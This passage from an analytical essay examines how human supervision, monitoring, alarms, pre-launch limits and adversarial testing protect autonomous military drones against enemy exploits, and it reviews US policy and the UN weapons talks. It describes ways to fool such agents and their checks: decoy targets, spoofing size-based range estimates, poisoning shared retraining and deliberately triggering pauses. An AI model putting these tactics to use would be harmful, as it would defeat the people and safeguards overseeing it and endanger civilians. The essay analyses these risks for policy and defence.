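The model adds up losses as if each engagement were separate, but weapons that share a policy also share its blind spots. Suppose an army sends a hundred identical drones into battle, each with a 2% chance of falling to an exploit. If those chances are independent, the army loses two drones on average, and the chance of losing ten or more is below one in ten thousand. If the exploit instead works on either every drone or none, the army loses all hundred in one battle out of fifty. The average loss is the same, so the model gives supervision the same value in both cases. But an army that loses a hundred drones at once may lose the battle, which is far worse than losing two drones in each of fifty battles.

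Scharre therefore wants armies to consider the combined damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed together. He sees human variety as a protection, since thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Small Wars Journal contrasts the Tornado shootdown of 2003, which it attributes to a single battery's identification system, with a future failure that would repeat in every system running the same AI model. This contrast is probably overstated, since Scharre reports that Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. He also reports that the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed the radar.

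Differences between supervisors could make supervision more valuable for a fleet than the model suggests. If ten supervisors each watch one drone, and each has an independent 30% chance of recognising the exploit, there is a 97% chance that at least one will recognise it and can warn the others if there is time. However, supervisors with the same training and displays will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, the chance that anyone recognises the exploit falls to 30%.

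The army could also vary the agents, but buying from several suppliers may not be enough. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of trading agents based on language models, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company. As the paper acknowledges, this may not hold outside financial markets.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that using one algorithm for every decision in a field is less of a problem than critics suppose. They doubt, for example, that it makes the same people more likely to be turned away everywhere. This is somewhat reassuring for an employer or a bank, but an army faces an enemy who gains from finding a flaw that all its weapons share.

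### What to count as a loss

The model treats every override as either a complete success or a mistake, but real corrections are often partial. A supervisor may recall a swarm after half of it is gone, or stop a bad attack without restoring the position the agent has already lost. In the first row of the table, supervision no longer reduces losses if the average correction saves less than 79 of the 100 units.

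A wrongful override can also cause a loss of far more than 10 units. If an officer wrongly stops an agent that is defending a ship, the ship may sink. If the loss from a wrongful override equals that from an uncorrected exploit, and the other numbers in the first row stay the same, the supervisor causes an average loss of 5.2 units and prevents 1.0. Adding him then reduces losses only if the enemy exploits the agent in almost 10% of engagements. The case for supervision is therefore much stronger for attacks that can wait than for urgent defence, even apart from the question of time.

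The value of *L* also depends on whose losses the army counts. If an enemy lures a drone into attacking a bus, the passengers die and the army loses one drone. An army that counted only its own equipment would set *L* very low and conclude that a supervisor was not worth the delay. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which would include harm to the passengers.

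The largest possible loss is a war that nobody intended. Scharre points out that a country might send armed autonomous drones to patrol a disputed area during a crisis, which could leave the decision to start fighting to a machine. Suppose one uncorrected exploit in a thousand starts a war, and a war counts as a loss of a million units. The average loss from an uncorrected exploit then rises from 100 units to 1,100, and even the supervisor who corrects only 30% of exploits prevents an average loss of 6.6 units per engagement while adding 0.79. But nobody can measure the chance of starting a war or the size of the loss, and different guesses would give almost any answer. For weapons that could start a war, the model shows little except that the decision to add a supervisor depends on the rarest and worst outcome.

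### When the enemy adapts

So far *q* has been a fixed number, but the enemy chooses it, and his choice may depend on the supervisor. Suppose the enemy gains 100 units from an exploit that works and spends 40 on each attempt, for instance on decoys. His average net gain is 10 units per attempt if the supervisor corrects half of the exploits, but at 65% he loses 5 units per attempt and has no reason to continue.

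*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* reaches a similar result for companies and hackers. A detector benefits the company more by deterring attacks than by catching them, and only if its detection rate is above a critical value, which depends on what the hacker stands to gain and lose. Below that value, hackers keep attacking, and the company can be worse off than with no detector.

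Deterring a military enemy is harder, because he has to know or guess how good the supervisor is, and he may have only one battle that matters. An enemy who isn't deterred can also use harmless feints to mislead the supervisor into wrongful overrides. If the share of wrongful overrides rises from 5% to just over 7%, supervision in the first row no longer reduces losses, even though the supervisor still corrects half of the exploits.

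When deterrence works, the supervisor's record looks as bad as possible even though he reduces losses. He never stops a real exploit, and all his overrides are wrong, just as they would be if the enemy had never found an exploit. Suppose the enemy would otherwise have exploited the agent in 2% of engagements and now never tries. The supervisor then prevents 2 units of loss per engagement and adds 0.8, for a net gain of 1.2. If the enemy keeps trying and the supervisor corrects half of the exploits, the net gain is 0.21.

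## What oversight is possible when a last-second veto is not?

A supervisor who has no time to judge a shot can still decide beforehand where the agent may fight, or ground it when its losses start to look unusual. An enemy can't rush these decisions the way he can rush a veto. But measures like these each work against only some exploits, and several do not prevent an exploit's first use.

### Limits set before launch

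In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the parameters and pressed the button that started the mission, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but never took over. The drone also relied on a map that people had drawn, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

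*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, the company that wrote the software, describes how the drone chooses targets. The drone looks for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, and scores each one it detects by a weighted formula whose criteria people can change for each mission. It pursues the vehicle with the highest score, and can switch if one with a higher score comes into view. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the target's last seen position. Scaleout and the press name different aircraft and targets, so they may be describing different flights.

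If an enemy guesses the formula and parks a dummy missile launcher in the area, every drone may go for the dummy and ignore the real command vehicle. Limits on area and target type keep the drones from following a lure into the next village, but they don't prevent this mistake, because the dummy is in the permitted area and looks like a permitted target. Limiting how many drones attack at once also helps. If a commander sends ten of his hundred drones and holds back the rest until he knows what the first ten hit, he loses ten drones instead of a hundred to an exploit that fools them all.

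Whatever enforces the limit must be hard to fool. Scaleout's software estimates a vehicle's distance by comparing its apparent size with the actual size of that type of vehicle. A dummy built at one and a half times life size and standing 300 metres away would look like a real vehicle at 200 metres, so a drone restricted to targets within 250 metres would wrongly accept it. A limit on the drone's own position would avoid that problem, but it depends on the drone locating itself correctly, which false GPS signals can prevent.

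Tight limits also force the agent to ignore a valuable target just outside its area. They can become outdated too, because civilians may enter the area after launch. Limiting the type of target does not guarantee safety either. The operators of the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had chosen "a target category, not a victim", as Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts it.

Once the enemy has jammed the link to a drone, limits set before launch are the only human control left. When the link works, these limits also help the supervisor, because it is easier to see on a map that the drone has left its assigned valley than to judge whether a manoeuvre is clever or foolish.

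### Watching for patterns

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, wants to give up the last-second veto. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he argues that people should decide in advance how a weapon balances the risk of missing a threat against the risk of hitting civilians. He gives the example of a soldier who sees a white van after a report has linked one to a threat. The soldier has only weak cues to go on, such as how the van moves, and Santoro thinks a model could learn any cue regular enough to guide the soldier. Instead of holding a veto, operators would be "vigilant monitors of system performance", watching for engagements that drift from the expected pattern and stepping in when the whole system seems to be failing.

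Santoro anticipates the objection that some situations are too new for any model. He asks why one person under extreme time pressure would do better than a model trained on extensive data. At least in games, a person can do better against exploits by looking at the same position differently. KataGo had far more experience of Go than any human, yet a beginner could have saved it from the cyclic attack without any extra information. Santoro's point about time pressure is stronger, since that beginner would have had minutes to look at the board.

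His monitors would be good at catching an exploit that the enemy uses repeatedly but sparingly. In the earlier example, where the enemy uses an exploit in one engagement out of ten, supervisors who waited for thirty engagements had about a two in three chance of detecting it. An analyst who pools a hundred engagements from several supervisors, and investigates after six or more losses, will detect it about 98% of the time, with a false alarm in fewer than 2% of periods without an exploit. By then the agents will have lost about nine engagements to the exploit.

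Monitoring doesn't delay individual actions and causes few wrongful overrides, so it can be worthwhile even when exploits are rare. But it needs records. The Swedish drone's software saves each detection and sends it to the ground station and other drones when a link is available, so a monitor can receive the record of a jammed flight later if the drone survives. Monitoring also requires knowing what is normal, which will be difficult when the weather, the terrain and the enemy all change in the same week.

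This kind of monitoring is still human oversight. It can replace the veto against exploits that do a little damage each time, but not against one that sinks a ship on its first use, because people need to see more than one event to recognize a pattern.

### Alarms that call a person or pause the agent

An automatic alarm can react within a single engagement. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, describe an unmanned boat that must hold its position to launch a weapon. Seaweed fouls the propeller, and the software compensates by running the engine harder. Everything looks fine to the operator until the engine reaches its limit and the boat suddenly fails. They call such automation brittle and propose "graceful degradation", in which the software would alert the operator early that it is compensating and show how fast the problem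 is growing, while gradually handing back control.

The paper, published by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, proposes research and reports no tests. The idea suits problems the agent is already compensating for, such as a jammer that pushes a drone off course. It is poorly suited to a blind spot like KataGo's, because KataGo wasn't compensating for anything and evaluated its position as winning. An alarm for exploits has to measure something outside the agent's own judgement, such as how many drones have stopped reporting in the last minute or whether radar and camera data match.

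Cowen and Williams also prefer "management by consent", where the system waits for the operator to agree, to "management by exception", where it acts unless he objects. They think consent keeps him mentally engaged. But they don't apply this preference when there is almost no time, which will be common with hypersonic weapons, the subject of their work. An alarm that hands control to a person in such a situation leaves him no time to understand the problem.

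The alternative is an alarm that acts by itself, which might make a drone circle, return home or switch to a simpler policy. It acts at machine speed and needs no communications link, so it takes the supervisor's place during the engagement, much as an automatic system pulls a fighter aircraft away from the ground when the pilot has blacked out. But avoiding the ground is an unusually clear task, and nobody has a similarly clear definition of being exploited.

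An enemy who learns what triggers the pause can also trigger it deliberately. If drones turn back whenever two sensors disagree, the enemy only has to make two sensors disagree to stop an attack. For an attacking drone, that means a failed mission, which may be acceptable. For a system defending a ship against missiles, a pause could be worse than the exploit, so the ship needs another defence to fall back on when the alarm pauses the system.

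### Planned points of re-entry

An army can also decide before a mission when a person will take back control. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp assume that states will field fully autonomous weapons that can comply with the law of war. They still want states to build in command pathways that let a person take back control when something happens that the data didn't prepare the weapon for.

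The stages of a mission are natural places for such points. Scaleout's software treats reconnaissance, ranking targets and closing in as separate modules, and the drone can carry out reconnaissance alone. A commander could therefore let it find and rank vehicles by itself but require approval before it approaches one. A demonstration in Florida in the same month as the Swedish test did include a person at that stage. According to Auterion (2026), whose software the drones used, one operator commanded three strike drones against three targets. Defense and Munitions reports that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach.

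An operator's check before the drone's approach could catch the dummy missile launcher if he has better information than the drone or knows that the enemy has no launchers in that area. It would not catch an exploit that begins after he has authorised the strike. The check also requires a working link at the right moment, and it becomes less reliable as the number of targets grows. One person can think about three targets, but with thirty he is likely to approve whatever the software proposes.

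Jensen and Sharp expect people to hesitate to intervene even when they have time. The better the weapon's record, the more its operators will doubt their own judgement when it conflicts with the weapon's output. Jensen and Sharp therefore want states to stress that intervening is desirable when circumstances call for it. They also want to hold people responsible for interventions that turn out badly, unless the intervention was justifiable at the time.

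These two wishes conflict when exploits are rare. In the worked example from the previous section, five out of six of a useful supervisor's overrides are mistakes. A military court that understood those odds would find most of the mistakes justifiable, but a court that saw only that an officer had switched off a properly working weapon and lost the battle might not. If it ruled against him, other officers would learn to leave their weapons alone. An army could reduce officers' fear of such a ruling by writing down in advance which signs justify taking over.

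Planned re-entry complements the other measures more than it replaces them. When an alarm or a monitor flags a suspected problem, a human can review it at a planned re-entry point. This works best if limits on the agent keep it out of serious trouble between those points.

### Withdrawal and retraining

After-action review comes too late for the engagement it examines, but it is the only measure that can remove an exploit rather than contain it. Scaleout offers a fast version. It expects camouflage and new types of target to make its models less accurate over time, so each ground station retrains its model on what its own battalion has seen. The stations share only the changes to their models, not the data, and the system automatically combines the changes and sends the result to everyone. If one battalion meets a new kind of camouflage, every other unit should recognise it after the next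 round of training. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* adds that Scaleout is working with the company AI Verse to combine this method with artificial training data.

This would help against a disguise, which stays the same until the enemy repaints his vehicles. It would probably help less against an opponent who trains a new attack on each new version, as researchers did with KataGo. Automatic updates also let an enemy who knows that the drones learn from what they see show them misleading things for weeks before he attacks. Sharing every update gives all the drones the same model, so a mistake introduced by one battalion's data can reach the whole army. Having a person test each update before it goes out would delay it by hours or days, but would not delay the drones' decisions during an engagement.

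Withdrawing the agent is cruder but more reliable, because it stops every exploit of that agent, known or unknown. Unless the army has kept an older weapon or trained people to do the same job, it also loses that capability, which may have been the enemy's aim. An army that can't manage without the agent can't realistically ground it, whatever a review finds.

### Testing and variety

Two other measures need no supervisor while the agent is fighting. The first is adversarial testing, in which developers train an attacker against their own agent before an enemy does. In Go, training an attacker took only a fraction of the computing used to train KataGo. Developers would also have advantages over an enemy, because they have the exact agent rather than an imitation and can look inside its network.

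Testing cannot replace supervision, because developers cannot repair every flaw they find. In Go, repairs to AI players stopped the known attack but failed against new ones. If repairs were reliable, testing would be better than supervision, since it would work before anyone got hurt.

Testing is more useful as a complement to human oversight. If developers find a blind spot they can't repair, they can describe it to supervisors, who will then need much less time to recognise an attempt to exploit it. Developers can also build an alarm for it, or keep the agent away from places where it is likely to come up. Apart from the computing required, the main drawback is that a list of known blind spots is hard to keep secret, because enemies would want to steal it and many supervisors would have to read it for it to be useful.

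The second measure is to field agents with different policies, which makes a total loss much less likely but smaller losses more likely. In the earlier example, an army loses all hundred of its drones in one battle out of fifty because they share a policy. If it instead uses four policies for 25 drones each, and their blind spots are unrelated but have the same chance of causing failure, the average loss is still two drones per battle. The chance of losing all hundred falls to about one in six million, while the chance of losing at least 25 rises from 2% to almost 8%.

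The four policies would probably share some blind spots, since several Go programs were vulnerable to the same cyclic attack. Four policies also cost more to build, test and maintain than one, and supervisors have to learn how each one normally behaves.

Using a variety of policies can substitute for supervision in protecting a fleet from total loss, since it works even if nobody notices the exploit. It also helps human monitors work out why drones are losing. If one of four types of drone starts losing while the other three do well over the same ground and in the same weather, those conditions are probably not the cause. Monitors can't make this comparison when the whole fleet uses a single policy.

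### What the American rules require

The Pentagon's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and had its first major update in January 2023 (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls that requirement a myth that even Pentagon officials repeat. Some kinds of autonomous weapon also need a review by senior officials, though most of that review can be waived in cases of urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense. Its experts thought the 2023 text made the process clearer without adding major new limits.

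The directive takes the enemy into account. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version lists enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, alongside human error and faulty software. It also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for further instructions. Humans therefore set the limits before launch, and an operator may decide what happens next if the weapon reaches them.

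Its stated aim, however, is to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. That covers an exploit that lures a drone into attacking a bus. It fits less well with one that makes an agent retreat, wait or chase decoys while the enemy drives past, since the agent then attacks nothing it shouldn't. The testing rules could catch such a weakness, but a tester could satisfy the words "adaptive adversaries" by having a few clever officers play the enemy for a week. That might not be enough, since finding the Go attacks took a program that played a very large number of games against its victim.

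By July 2026, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the update is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. Gallego warned against shortening tests or weakening human judgement. The deadline passed no later than October, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

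Both parts of the order could make agents easier to exploit. A search for blind spots takes time, so it would be easy to cut from a shorter test programme. If developers build an agent from open-source AI, the enemy can download the same model and practise in advance on something close to the real weapon.

According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

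### The weapons convention talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. The 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

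The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

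The argument in Geneva is mainly about legality and accountability. Russia holds that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, while most governments at the conference think that lawmakers never designed it for automated targeting. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's complaint about the experts' latest report also concerns accountability. The report covers human control before and during deployment, but once a drone is jammed, only what people did before launch counts towards liability, and he fears that operators will escape blame for what happens next.

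These questions only partly overlap with exploitation. If an enemy lures a drone into killing civilians, there is a legal question of who is responsible. But using the same blind spot to destroy the drones one after another is an effective tactic that breaks no law. A rule requiring human control could help against both, but only if it gives the supervisor enough time and information to notice that something is wrong. A rule that requires only a signature and a button might satisfy the lawyers without protecting the agent.

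Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build the weapons to be held liable, which might do more. A company that had to pay for foreseeable failures would have a reason to look for blind spots before selling a weapon. It would have less reason to look for blind spots that only cause an army to lose battles. The armies that buy the weapons would have to look for those themselves, and they are unlikely to share what they find with the other delegations in Geneva.
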